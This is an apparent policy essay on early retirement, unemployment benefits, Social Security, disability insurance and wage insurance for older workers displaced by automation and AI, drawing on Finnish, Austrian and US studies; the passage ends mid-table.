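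Much of the extra work probably came from employers keeping people they would otherwise have dismissed, so these figures don't show that a displaced 57-year-old could easily find a new job. Kyyrä and Wilke had earlier found that private-sector workers' risk of unemployment at least doubled at the age when the tunnel opened. VATT Institute for Economic Research's *Shortening the period of extended unemployment benefits increases employment among older workers* likewise says the scheme encourages companies to aim dismissals at older people who qualify.

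It also gives those people less reason to look for work. In *To Search or Not to Search?*, Kyyrä and Ollikainen (2006) studied the effect of an earlier increase in the age limit, in 1997. They later published an estimate that about half of the unemployed people who qualified for the extension had stopped searching entirely.

### When technology and the tunnel combine

Technology and generous benefits can each lead older people to stop working. Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, tested whether the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They followed Finnish private-sector employees aged 50 to 64 from 2007 to 2017, with about 3.1 million yearly observations, and scored each occupation for its risk of automation. In simplified form, their model was:

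Yearly chance of leaving work = baseline + *a* × automation risk + *b* × tunnel access + *c* × (automation risk × tunnel access)

If *c* is positive, access to the tunnel matters more for people in jobs that machines could do, and if it is zero, the effects add up. Because the age limit changed, the effect of access can be separated from the effect of getting older. A 57-year-old machine operator could enter the tunnel in 2010, but a 57-year-old operator in 2013 had to wait another year.

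The table shows how much each combination raised the yearly chance of leaving work, after adjusting for education, sex, marital status and region. "High risk" means one standard deviation above the average.

| Automation risk of the job | Access to the tunnel | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | 0 |
| High | No | 0.9 |
| Average | Yes | 1.8 |
| High | Yes | 4.0 |

The separate effects of high automation risk and tunnel access on the chance of leaving add up to 2.6 percentage points. Their interaction adds another 1.3 points, after rounding. Workers aged 57 and 58 without access had an average chance of leaving of 5.1 percent a year, so the combination raised it to about 9 percent, an increase of nearly 80 percent.

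A plausible explanation is that new technology gives an employer a reason to cut staff, and extended benefits affect whom it dismisses. If accounting software leaves a firm with one bookkeeper too many, dismissing the 59-year-old may seem kinder than dismissing a 45-year-old who would have no income after two years. The 59-year-old also has less reason to learn the software. Yashiro and colleagues can't tell how many people were dismissed and how many chose to leave.

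People in high-risk jobs also left through disability pensions. Before they had access to the tunnel, this was slightly more common than leaving through unemployment. Once they had access, the effect of automation risk on unemployment was more than twice its effect on disability. Surprisingly, access did not draw people away from disability pensions, whose use also rose.

The interaction was strongest among people with only basic education, weaker among those with secondary education, and too small to distinguish from zero among those with a university-level degree. Graduates in high-risk jobs left work more often than other graduates, but access to the tunnel had much less effect on them.

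Yashiro and colleagues used their estimates to simulate different rules. If the tunnel opened at 57, workers in high-risk occupations would be 16 percentage points less likely than those in low-risk occupations to still have a job at 63. Opening it at 59 would narrow the gap to 15 points, and abolishing the extension would narrow it to 10. The gap would narrow almost entirely because people in high-risk occupations would work longer. The simulation assumes that the tunnel's effect is the same at every age from the late fifties to 64, which the researchers couldn't test using the past reforms.

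High-risk jobs are often physically tiring, which alone could make people leave early. This is less likely to explain the interaction, because the work would need to have become harder to bear at exactly the ages and in the years when the tunnel was open. The risk scores describe older forms of automation, which is a bigger problem for applying the result to AI. Only 2 percent of workers in the high-risk jobs had a university-level degree, while AI can do much of the work in many graduate jobs. The Finnish evidence probably applies best to clerical workers, whose entry into unemployment rose particularly sharply between ages 58 and 60.

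### Austria's four years of benefits

In the 1980s, Austria's state-owned steel industry was shrinking and laying people off. In June 1988 the government extended unemployment benefits from 52 weeks to 209 weeks in 28 of about 100 labor market districts. People qualified if they were at least 50, had worked for 15 of the previous 25 years and had lived in one of the districts for six months. The program ended in six districts in January 1992 and in the rest in August 1993.

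Men in Austria could draw an old-age pension from 60, and a special allowance covered the year before that. A man could therefore normally leave work at 58 and live on benefits until his pension, or at 55 in the chosen districts. Austria also relaxed its medical test for disability pensions at age 55, so a man who lost his job at 51 could draw unemployment benefits for four years and then apply under the easier rules.

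*Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement* (Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller, 2015) compares people in the program's districts who lost their jobs with those elsewhere, before, during and after the program. It excludes former steelworkers, whose prospects would have been worse in those districts anyway. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share who never returned to work and ended up on a pension.

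| Job losers | All early retirement | Through a disability pension | Without a disability pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 50–54 | +15.6 | +12.0 | +3.6 |
| Men aged 55–57 | +14.5 | −9.5 | +24.0 |
| Women aged 50–52 | +28.6 | −6 | +34.5 |

For the younger men, the extra benefits mostly served as a bridge to a disability pension. Men aged 55 to 57 could already apply for one under the easier rules, but many now drew unemployment benefits until their old-age pension instead. About 40 percent of the increase in men taking this second route (9.5 of 24 percentage points) replaced disability pensions. Women could draw an old-age pension at 55, which explains why the program affected them at younger ages.

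The evidence mostly suggests that spillovers from the steel crisis do not explain these results. The differences between districts disappeared when the program ended, and workers in the same districts who lost their jobs at ages 45 to 49 were no more likely to retire early than those elsewhere. The effects were only slightly smaller when Inderbitzin and colleagues compared men living within 30 minutes' drive of the program's border.

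More people aged 55 to 57 also became unemployed in the program's districts. The increase was concentrated among long-serving, highly paid workers and in the machinery industry. Unemployment claims jumped in the last quarter of 1991, just before the program ended in six districts, and rose again in the months before it ended everywhere. Some employers and workers evidently arranged departures while the better benefits were still available.

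### What the benefits were worth

Before the Austrian program, about a quarter of the men who lost jobs at 50 to 54 in its districts already retired early, as did more than half of those aged 55 to 57. These men would probably have spent those years without work anyway, and the longer benefits replaced means-tested assistance worth about 70 percent as much. In Finland, too, the tunnel protected incomes well. Kyyrä and Pesola found that people who had to wait two more years for it earned 9 percent more in wages over the decade, but their total taxable income was less than 4 percent higher, because benefits made up much of the difference for people who could enter it sooner.

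This protection was expensive in Austria because it also changed people's behavior. Inderbitzin and colleagues estimate that it cost the government about €12,100 for each eligible job loser, about seven times the roughly €1,700 it would have cost if everyone had behaved as they did without the program.

That could still be worthwhile if an extra euro means far more to an unemployed person than to someone in work. Before the program, benefits replaced about 42 percent of take-home pay over five years. In a standard economic model:

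Value of a euro to an unemployed person, relative to a worker = (1 ÷ 0.42)^γ

γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A review of studies based on how much people choose to work found an average γ of 0.71, which makes the euro worth about 1.85 times as much to the unemployed person. The program would have needed a ratio of 7, or a γ of 2.25, to be justified, so Inderbitzin and colleagues concluded that it was too generous. Estimates of γ vary widely, though, and the calculation leaves out the distress of searching for years in a place with few jobs.

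Leaving work early may also have harmed some men's health. Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues (2020) found in *Fatal Attraction?* that the Austrian program led eligible men to retire 5.5 months earlier on average, and women 8.5 months earlier. They estimated that retiring a year earlier raised men's risk of premature death by 5.5 percent and shortened their lives by 2.2 months, but they found no significant effect for women. These estimates assume that the program affected health only through earlier retirement.

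Kyyrä and Pesola found no effect on deaths in Finland, but they followed people only until the end of 2015, when the oldest were 66. The Austrian researchers followed people for longer. Retirement Income Journal's *In Austria, earlier retirement was associated with earlier death* reports that an earlier version of the study measured deaths before age 73. The Finnish result therefore doesn't rule out an effect later in life similar to the one in Austria.

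### Whether early retirement makes room for the young

Governments have often defended early retirement as a way to create jobs for young people. In 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, urged workers to retire at 55 so that their sons and daughters could have jobs. The argument assumes that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, an idea economists call the lump of labor.

Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010), in *Introduction and Summary*, drew on studies of twelve countries to test whether early retirement opens jobs for young people. Germany made early retirement much more attractive in 1972. Over the next four years, employment fell by 7 percentage points among people aged 55 to 64 and by 2 points among those aged 20 to 24. Denmark introduced an early retirement benefit in 1979. Between 1978 and 1983, employment among men aged 61 to 65 fell by almost 23 points, while youth employment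 fell by about 4 points and youth unemployment rose by about 4 points. When Germany later reduced its incentives to retire early, older people's employment rose and youth employment did not fall.

The oil crises of the 1970s hit both countries while older people were leaving work, and a recession hurts workers of all ages. After adjusting for economic growth and the size of the manufacturing sector, Gruber and colleagues still found that a rise of 1 point in older people's employment went with a rise of 0.5 to 0.9 points in youth employment across the twelve countries. The increase in youth employment is probably too large to be the effect of later retirement, and some of it must reflect good economic years that helped everyone. The evidence is strong against the claim that each retirement frees a job for a young person, but much weaker for the claim that later retirement creates jobs.

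Early retirement can still help other local job seekers for a while. Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller found that job seekers who lived in the Austrian program's districts but didn't qualify for it found work faster than similar people elsewhere, probably because they had less competition. But this requires employers to be hiring. A firm that uses early retirement to shrink a department has no vacancies for young workers, and US firms have already been hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI.

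### Offering early retirement in response to AI

A government that offered long unemployment benefits to people over 55 in AI-exposed jobs would probably lose more workers than AI alone would displace. Employers would have a gentler way to dismiss older staff, and the staff would have less reason to learn the new tools. But withholding the benefits would not keep everyone in work. Even without extended benefits, the Finnish simulation shows a 10-point employment gap at age 63 between workers in high-risk and low-risk jobs, and those left without work would need some income.

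The decision is also hard to reverse. Very few Austrians returned to work once they were drawing a pension. If the slump in hiring turns out to have another cause, or firms later find they need experienced people to supervise AI, most of those who retired at 57 will not come back.

Delaying the extra benefits until after a long job search doesn't solve the problem. Finland's extension began after 100 weeks without work, yet it still affected layoffs because everyone could anticipate it. Charging employers seems to work better. Large Finnish firms had to pay up to 80 percent of the cost of their former employees' extended benefits, and Hakola and Uusitalo found that an earlier version of this charge reduced early exits. Large manufacturers still used the tunnel heavily, however.

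As Finland phases out the extension, it is relying on a fee charged to larger employers that lay off people aged 55 and over. Kela's *New type of restructuring protection introduced for persons aged 55 or over* describes the fee, which helps pay for a cash grant and for training worth about two months' wages. Few people have used the training, and Työllisyysrahasto (2026), the fund that finances it, warns that this could lead to a lower fee, which would do less to discourage layoffs.

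The case for long benefits is strongest where an area's main employer closes and its workers are too close to their pensions to recover the cost of moving or retraining. A program limited to such places would still need a carefully chosen end date, because layoffs surged before Austria's deadlines. In the United States, regular unemployment benefits usually last only 26 weeks, so an American who loses a job at 58 can't live on them until a pension starts and has to rely on savings, a new job or disability insurance.

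## Social Security, disability benefits and savings in the United States

An American laid off at 56 will usually run out of unemployment benefits years before qualifying for Social Security retirement benefits at 62 or for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, at 65. How much a layoff costs a worker therefore depends partly on how close the worker is to those ages.

Unemployment insurance treats all ages alike. The table shows the protections that change with age for people born in 1960 or later.

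| Age at job loss | Extra tax on withdrawals from a former employer's plan | Extra tax on withdrawals from an individual account | Social Security pension | Years until Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | None | 10% | In 6 years | 9 |
| 60 | None | None | In 2 years | 5 |
| 62 | None | None | 70% of the full amount | 3 |
| 65 | None | None | 87% of the full amount | 0 |

People who take money out of retirement savings before age 59 and a half normally pay a 10 percent tax on top of income tax. The IRS, the federal tax agency, makes an exception for those who leave a job in or after the year they turn 55. A chart from the IRS (2012) shows that the exception covers an employer's plan, such as a 401(k), but not an individual retirement account. A 56-year-old who moves an old 401(k) into an individual account, as many people do, would pay an extra $2,000 on a $20,000 withdrawal.

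### The gap before 62

Many people lose their health insurance along with their job. They can usually stay on the employer's plan for another 18 months, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Someone laid off at 56 would then need other coverage for the seven and a half years until Medicare starts at 65.

Older workers who lose health insurance along with their jobs may be covered by a spouse's plan. Otherwise they can buy a policy, but in most states insurers may charge a 64-year-old three times as much as a 21-year-old. Congress let the more generous subsidies it introduced in 2021 expire at the end of 2025. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, but under a 2025 law, states that have expanded it are due to start requiring many adults under 65, from January 2027, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month.

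Coile, Levine and McKnight (2014) found that Americans who experienced a recession in their late fifties died sooner than those who did not. The first group also spent several years with less work, less health insurance and less medical care. The study doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the earlier deaths, but people in their late fifties were too young for both Social Security retirement benefits and Medicare.

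Workers who lose their jobs in their fifties often don't have enough savings to last until 62, when they can first claim Social Security retirement benefits. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, roughly four in ten families headed by someone aged 55 to 64 had no retirement account. Among those with one, the median balance was $185,000. Ignoring investment returns, someone who began withdrawing $40,000 a year from that balance on turning 56 would run out before turning 61.

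In an AARP (2025) survey of people aged 50 and over, 39 percent said their main reason for working or looking for work was to pay for basic expenses, and 8 percent said they wanted to save more for retirement. People without a college degree were more likely than graduates to say they could never afford to retire, but less likely to have a job. Clerical workers, who often have low savings and high AI exposure, could also be out of work and unable to afford to retire after a layoff.

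### What claiming at 62 costs

Claiming Social Security at 62 instead of 67 permanently cuts the monthly retirement benefit by 30 percent, and waiting until 70 raises it by 24 percent, according to ABC News' *A new law aims to help retirees decide when to claim* (2026). Claiming at 65 cuts it by 13.3 percent, according to Kiplinger's *What's My Social Security Full Retirement Age?*

Suppose a secretary is due $2,000 a month at 67. If she claims at 62, she gets $1,400 a month and has received $84,000 by the time she turns 67. After that she gets $600 a month less than if she had waited:

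Break-even age = 67 years + ($84,000 ÷ $600) months = 67 years + 140 months = 78 years and 8 months

The table shows her total pension in today's dollars, before interest.

| Age at claim | Monthly pension | Total by age 75 | Total by age 85 | Total by age 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $1,400 | $218,400 | $386,400 | $554,400 |
| 65 | $1,733 | $208,000 | $416,000 | $624,000 |
| 67 | $2,000 | $192,000 | $432,000 | $672,000 |
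| 70 | $2,480 | $148,800 | $446,400 | $744,000 |

If she could invest the early payments at 3 percent a year above inflation, her break-even age would be almost 83. A displaced worker who needs the money for rent can't invest it, though claiming early may save her from borrowing at a much higher rate.

Being forced to claim Social Security early is hardest on people who live long and have little other income. By claiming early instead of at 67, the secretary receives $26,400 more over her lifetime if she dies at 75, but $117,600 less if she lives to 95. Claiming early lowers her income after 67 by 30 percent if she has only Social Security, and by 12 percent if she also has a company pension of $3,000 a month. She could avoid the reduction by living on savings until 67, but replacing the $1,400 monthly benefit for five years would take $84,000.

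Losing a job can also shrink the pension itself. Social Security bases it on a person's 35 best-paid years, adjusted for wage growth, and its estimates assume that people keep earning until they claim. Suppose the secretary would have earned $50,000 a year from 62 to 67, and five early years at $20,000 now count instead. The formula replaces 32 cents of each extra dollar at her level of earnings:

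Reduction in monthly pension at 67 = (5 × $30,000 ÷ 420 months) × 0.32 = $114

Her pension at 62 would then be about $1,320, not $1,400.

A 62-year-old who claims Social Security after a layoff and then finds a good job can avoid part of the reduction for claiming early. People can withdraw a claim within 12 months if they repay the benefits. If they keep the claim and earn more than about $24,500 a year before 67, Social Security withholds part of their pension and raises later payments to make up for it.

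### How often job loss leads to an early pension

About a quarter of the people who began drawing retirement benefits in 2025 claimed at 62, ABC News reports. Some were ill, some had lost jobs, and others wanted to stop working.

Coile and Levine (2007) used national surveys to compare retirement in periods of high and low unemployment. People were more likely to retire when jobs were scarce, but only once they were old enough to claim Social Security. More generous unemployment insurance made little consistent difference. They concluded that Social Security may in some ways protect older people who lose their jobs better than unemployment insurance does. In later work, they found that people who had faced high unemployment as they approached retirement had lower Social Security income in their seventies.

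A recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, so it probably leads more people to claim Social Security early than the same number of layoffs would in a strong economy. If some employers cut jobs because of AI while others are hiring, some 62-year-olds who are laid off could find work instead of claiming benefits, although the slow hiring of 2026 makes that harder.

Sanzenbacher cites a 2019 study written with Munnell and Rutledge as evidence that people who lose their jobs often retire early. Using data from the Health and Retirement Study, it found that 37 percent of workers retired earlier than planned. Poor health mattered more than job loss, and all the setbacks measured, including family and financial ones, together explained only about a quarter of early retirements. Losing a job greatly changes people's retirement plans, but relatively few people lose one in the years just before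 retirement.

### Disability insurance after a layoff

Disability insurance pays the full pension at any age before 67. A 62-year-old due $2,000 at 67 would get about that much if approved, compared with $1,400 from claiming retirement benefits early. They would also qualify for Medicare two years after payments began. So a layoff gives someone with a bad back, who might otherwise have kept working, a strong reason to apply. Applicants generally need to have worked for about five of the ten years before they became disabled, so someone who stops working at 56 would have to become disabled by about 61 to qualify.

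Social Security officials approve some disability applicants because their condition is on a list of severe impairments. For the others, they ask whether the person can still do any job held in the past five years and, if not, whether the person could adjust to other work.

Age matters only in the last of these questions. From age 50, applicants usually qualify if they can do only desk work and have no skills that would transfer to it. From 55, they can qualify even if they can still do light work, which involves standing for much of the day and lifting up to 20 pounds. From 60, officials count skills as transferable to light work only if the new job would be very similar to the old one.

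Suppose a warehouse worker and a bookkeeper, both 56, injure their backs and can now do only light work. The warehouse worker will probably qualify for disability benefits if he has no transferable skills. The bookkeeper won't qualify, because she can still do bookkeeping, even if software has taken over most bookkeeping jobs.

In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that officials can deny disability benefits to applicants who are still able to do their previous job, without asking whether such jobs still exist in significant numbers. Pauline Thomas, who applied at 53, had run an elevator until her employer eliminated the job, and she was still able to do that work. When officials consider whether an applicant could do other work, they must show that the jobs exist, but by law they must ignore whether anyone would hire the applicant. The occupational data they use was last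 updated in 1991, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025).

Job losses nevertheless bring many people into the program. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021) compared states by when and how severely the Great Recession hit them, and estimated that the recession led to almost a million extra applications. Officials approved about 42 percent of these, adding more than 400,000 people to the program. The extra applicants had less severe impairments than average, which fits the idea that many would have kept working if they had kept their jobs.

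The same three economists (2013) measured how benefits affect later work by using the fact that some officials approve more applications than others. About 23 percent of applicants had cases that a lenient official would approve and a strict one would reject. Two years later, employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher if none of them had received benefits. The program therefore keeps some people out of work, but most borderline applicants would have been without a job anyway. People over 50 who are refused benefits rarely return to work, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group that opposed tighter rules.

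Disability benefits also prevent serious financial harm. Deshpande, Gross and Su (2021) used the age cut-offs to compare otherwise similar applicants. Within three years of the decision, approval reduced bankruptcies by about 20 percent and foreclosures among homeowners by more than 30 percent.

### The plan to drop age from disability decisions

In 2025 the Trump administration prepared a rule that would have updated the occupational data used in disability decisions and reduced the role of age. Officials considered ignoring age entirely or raising the age threshold from 50 to 60, according to the Center for American Progress, which cited *The Washington Post*. Members of Congress objected in a letter that the rule would deny benefits to many people with severe impairments after a lifetime of work (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025).

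The government never published the details of the potential changes to Social Security Disability Insurance, so estimates of their effects rest on assumptions. Portside's *Potential Changes to Social Security Disability Insurance*, a reprint of an Urban Institute brief, estimated that eligibility could fall by up to 20 percent among new applicants and up to 30 percent among older ones. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities expected the greatest harm in the South and Appalachia, where more older people have little formal education and have done physical work.

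Supporters of such a change can argue that many 55-year-olds are healthier than people that age were when the age rules took effect in the late 1970s, and that fewer jobs now involve heavy lifting. But the résumé experiments suggest that age still makes it harder to get hired. Newer occupational data could also hurt applicants if it included office jobs that AI later eliminated, because officials might keep citing those jobs for years.

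Nextgov reported in November 2025 that the administration had abandoned the plan. Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the plan was also missing from the agency's list of planned rules in July 2026. The existing age rules therefore remain in force, though a future administration could revive the plan.

### The trust fund after 2032

The Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the fund that pays retirement and survivor benefits will run out of reserves in the last quarter of 2032. If Congress did nothing, incoming taxes would then cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits, so a pension of $1,400 would drop to $1,092. The separate disability fund can pay full benefits through at least 2100, so tighter disability rules are not needed to keep it solvent.

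Payroll taxes provide about 91 percent of the income of Social Security's retirement fund. If AI reduced total wages, the fund would run out sooner. But AI could also raise productivity and wages, which would help the fund. The trustees attribute this year's worse long-term outlook to lower birth rates, lower immigration and tax cuts, not AI.

Fear of the 2032 cut is a weak reason to claim early, because the cut would also apply to people already receiving retirement benefits. For someone who turns 62 at the end of 2026, total benefits from claiming at 67 would overtake those from claiming at 62 at age 78 years and 8 months without a cut. A lasting cut of 22 percent would raise that break-even age to about 81 years and 8 months, so waiting would still pay off for people who live well into their eighties.

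Congress is unlikely to let the full cut happen, but the parties disagree about how to avoid it. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. Their Social Security 2100 Act would raise benefits, tax all wages, and abolish the five-month wait before disability payments begin (Blake, 2026, *Social Security update*), but President Trump could veto it.

### Proposals to raise the retirement age

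In 2024 the Republican Study Committee, the largest group of conservatives in the House, proposed raising the retirement age to reflect longer lives, according to Axios' *House conservatives float changes to Social Security in budget proposal* (2024). By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any increase. The Claiming Age Clarity Act, which Trump signed on November 20, changes only the terms used for claiming ages. James (2026) reports in *Social Security Claiming Age Labels Are Changing Under New Bill* that the Social Security Administration has a year to replace "full retirement age" with "standard monthly benefit age".

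Raising the full retirement age cuts benefits at every claiming age. If Congress raised it to 69 and extended the current formula, the secretary would get $1,200 a month at 62 instead of $1,400, and $1,733 at 67 instead of $2,000. The Congressional Budget Office found that such an increase would cut annual benefits by an average of 13 percent, according to CBS News' *Social Security recipients face looming benefit cuts. Can the program be saved?* (2026).

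The savings to Social Security depend on which age Congress changes. The table uses estimates from the Social Security Administration's *Summary of Provisions That Would Change the Social Security Program* (2026) for the program's 75-year shortfall.

| Change | Share of the shortfall closed |
|---|---|
| Full retirement age rises to 68 for people who turn 62 in 2032 | 13% |
| Full retirement age rises to 69 for people who turn 62 in 2038, then slowly keeps rising | 32% |
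| Earliest claiming age rises from 62 to 65 for people who turn 62 in 2045 | −2% |

Raising only the earliest age for claiming Social Security saves no money because people who claim later get larger monthly benefits for the rest of their lives. The larger benefits would protect some of them from poverty at 85, but a displaced 62-year-old would need three years of other income before claiming.

None of these changes would take full effect quickly. A worker who is 61 in 2026 would lose little, while someone who is 50 could face both a full retirement age of 69 and many more years of AI progress. American Action Forum's *CBO Analyzes Policy to Raise Social Security's Retirement Age* explains that, because of the slow start, raising the age from 67 to 69 would not stop the trust fund from running out on schedule.

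### Whether people can work longer

The case for later retirement is that Americans live longer than when Social Security began, and many are healthy enough to work past 62. Coile, Milligan and Wise compared older people with members of an earlier generation who had the same risk of dying, and found that the later generation could have worked considerably more than it did. Office work is also less physically demanding than factory work.

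The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Retirement Age* describes lawmakers' concerns about unequal gains in life expectancy and about people in physically demanding jobs who can't keep working but may not qualify for disability benefits. Sanzenbacher adds that AI could push some workers out of work just as policymakers ask them to retire later.

AI's effect on older workers looks modest so far, even for programmers, so a longer career is still possible for most office workers. A higher retirement age could encourage people who keep their jobs to work longer, but someone who loses a job at 60 and can't find another would just get a smaller Social Security benefit.

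Congress could raise the retirement age and protect vulnerable older workers separately. *Social Security Reform Can Boost Incomes, Grow the Economy*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, describes a plan that combines a gradual increase with an anti-poverty benefit available from age 62. A bill from September 2026 would pay full benefits at 60 to people in physically demanding jobs, according to CBS News' *New bill would lower Social Security retirement age for some workers* (2026). It would help roofers and warehouse workers, but probably not a bookkeeper replaced by software.

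## Wage insurance for displaced workers over 50

Under wage insurance, if a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one, the government covers part of the difference for a limited time. This supports older people who go back to work, whereas unemployment benefits, disability insurance and early pensions mostly support those who have stopped working. From 2002 to 2022, the United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade.

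There is no real private market for wage insurance. People usually know better than an insurer how safe their jobs are, so the customers would mostly be those who expected to be laid off.

### Half the gap for two years

The payments were part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which otherwise offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, describe the rules of the permanent version, which began in 2009. A worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half of the lost pay for up to two years:

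Yearly payment = 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

Someone who used to earn $44,000 and now earned $36,000 would get $4,000 a year, or $8,000 in total. The program paid each person at most $10,000, so someone whose pay had dropped from $60,000 to $40,000 would reach the limit after one year. A new job that paid more than $50,000 didn't qualify at all. (Both limits were slightly higher in the first years.)

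The new job also had to be full-time, unless the worker worked at least 20 hours a week while in approved training. This rule stopped people from choosing to work less and having the government replace half the lost pay. But it also excluded many of the part-time jobs that people take in the years before they retire.

The program was very small, paying just over 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021, or about 2,300 a year. The average recipient got about $5,600.

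### How the payment changes a job search

Suppose the worker who used to earn $44,000 would normally turn down any job that paid less than $40,000. With wage insurance, the $36,000 job brings in $40,000 a year for the first two years. Her reservation wage should fall, though perhaps not all the way to $36,000, because the payments end. She also has more reason to apply for jobs, since an offer is now worth more to her.

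Workers who found a job quickly could also receive payments for longer. The two-year payment period began when a worker found a job or when regular unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. Someone who found work after four months could get the full two years, while someone who took a year could get only about 18 months.

Wage insurance may lead people to settle for poor jobs and still be in them, on low pay, when the payments stop. But a long search can also lower pay. Among the displaced workers Hyman and colleagues studied, those who took longer to find a job recovered a smaller share of their old earnings. Some of them may have had weaker prospects from the start, so the delay probably explains only part of the difference.

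### Comparing workers on either side of 50

The age limit made a regression discontinuity study possible. Hyman and colleagues used government earnings records from 24 states and Washington, D.C., to follow 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms whose employees had applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance. People who lost their jobs just after turning 50 could get wage insurance immediately. The researchers excluded people who turned 50 within 18 months after losing their jobs, because they could still become eligible.

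Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues used as a comparison group the 48,500 workers in the sample whose applications the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance.

Effect of wage insurance = (jump at 50 among approved workers) − (jump at 50 among denied workers)

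Two years after the layoff, the employment rate among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher for those just above the age limit than for those just below it. Among denied workers, it was 7.7 points lower for those just above the limit. The difference between these two gaps gives an effect of about 16.5 points.

Age 55 provides a check on this method because the disability rules loosened again at that age but the wage insurance rules did not change. Employment among approved workers dropped at 55 by about as much as it had dropped at 50 among denied workers. This suggests that the disability rules have a large effect on displaced workers and that wage insurance caused the increase at 50.

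### Four years after the layoff

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect had faded to about zero by the end of the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned $18,260 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify. That is 27 percent more than the younger group's $68,630.

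| Outcome over four years | Just under 50 | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first new job | 17.8 months | −3.0 months |
| Total time without work | 21.5 months | −3.8 months |
| Found any job | 79.9% | No clear change |
| Earnings in first full quarter back at work | $7,929 | No clear change |
| Changed industry | 69.1% | No clear change |
| Total earnings | $68,630 | +$18,260 |

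Wage insurance got people back to work sooner, but it didn't increase the share who ever found a job. About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from spending more time employed. The rest came from higher pay, mostly in the fourth year. Hyman and colleagues found no difference in job quality that would explain the higher pay.

Starting pay didn't fall, even though the insurance should have made people willing to accept less. Hyman and colleagues think shorter searches offset this effect, because people received better offers when their layoff was still recent. The results were similar for men and women, for people with more and less education, and in counties with high and low unemployment.

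The true effect may be smaller than these estimates. Much of the earnings estimate comes from the drop among denied workers. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), shows that approved workers just over 50 earned only about $10,000 more than those just under 50. The estimate of the time saved before the first new job is also imprecise, with a plausible range from less than one month to about five. When Hyman and colleagues put the program's rules into a standard job-search model, it predicted a saving of about a month and a half.

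The comparison group was approved workers under 50, who could get retraining and had to attend it to keep their extended unemployment benefits, so some of them were out of work because they were in class. The study therefore measures the effect of adding wage insurance to a program that already kept some people out of work for a while. The effect could be different for someone who would otherwise get only ordinary unemployment benefits.

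*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia, found a smaller benefit. Workers aged 50 to 54 were more likely than those aged 45 to 49 to have a job in the first three years, but afterwards they earned the same or slightly less. The study could not remove the effect of the disability rules because it had no comparison group of denied workers, so it probably understates the benefit. Only 30 percent of the older group received any payments, even though everyone in the data had used some kind of government employment service.

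### Why the program paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance brought the government $10,818 per eligible worker through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. It cost about $2,970 per worker in payments and $149 in administration, for a net gain of roughly $7,700. The estimate excludes savings on retraining and disability insurance, which would have increased the gain.

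Slightly more than half of the gain came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which approved workers could draw for much longer than other Americans. If benefits stop after 26 weeks, getting someone back to work in month 15 instead of month 18 saves nothing on benefits. Without those savings, the extra taxes would be somewhat less than $5,400 per worker, which would still cover the cost of about $3,100. But if the effect on earnings were also only half as large, the program would lose a few hundred dollars per person, which is still cheap by the standards of job programs.

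### How far the result carries

The study estimates the effect at exactly age 50, when most people have well over a decade of work left. The effect could be larger or smaller at 60. At that age, two years of payments would cover more of the remaining career, which makes a lower-paid job more attractive. But a 60-year-old can claim Social Security in two years and may prefer to wait. Wage insurance also doesn't help someone who gets no job offers, and employers call back older applicants less often.

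The approved workers also differed from the office workers most exposed to AI. Only 17 percent had a college degree, compared with 28 percent of displaced workers nationally. They weren't all factory workers, since the program also covered workers at suppliers and customers of firms hurt by trade, including service firms. Hyman and colleagues focused on the half of approved applications where they expected the most people to use the insurance. Their estimate of the earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strict this selection was.

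The study found no sign that wage insurance helped people leave shrinking industries. Advocates had hoped it would do this by supporting workers while they learned a new line of work on the job. Most displaced workers changed industry, but those eligible for the insurance were no more likely to do so than those who weren't. This is disappointing for anyone who wants to use the policy to move people out of occupations that AI is shrinking.

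A large program might work less well than a small one. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for the trade program, too few to affect other job seekers' chances much. If millions were eligible, some of them would take jobs that a 45-year-old without the insurance would have gotten, so total employment would rise less than employment among insured workers. Employers could also start offering lower wages, because someone with wage insurance who accepts $2,000 less a year loses only $1,000 while the payments last. Employers didn't know which applicants were eligible under the trade program, but they could easily guess if everyone over 50 was.

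### Canada and Germany

Tests of wage insurance in Canada and Germany were much less successful. The table shows what each program would have paid someone whose new job paid 8,000 a year less, in local currency and ignoring any limits.

| Program | First year | Second year | Restrictive condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 2009 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Layoff certified as caused by trade |
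| Canada | 6,000 | 6,000 | Full-time job within 26 weeks |
| Germany | 4,000 | 2,400 | Application before starting the job |

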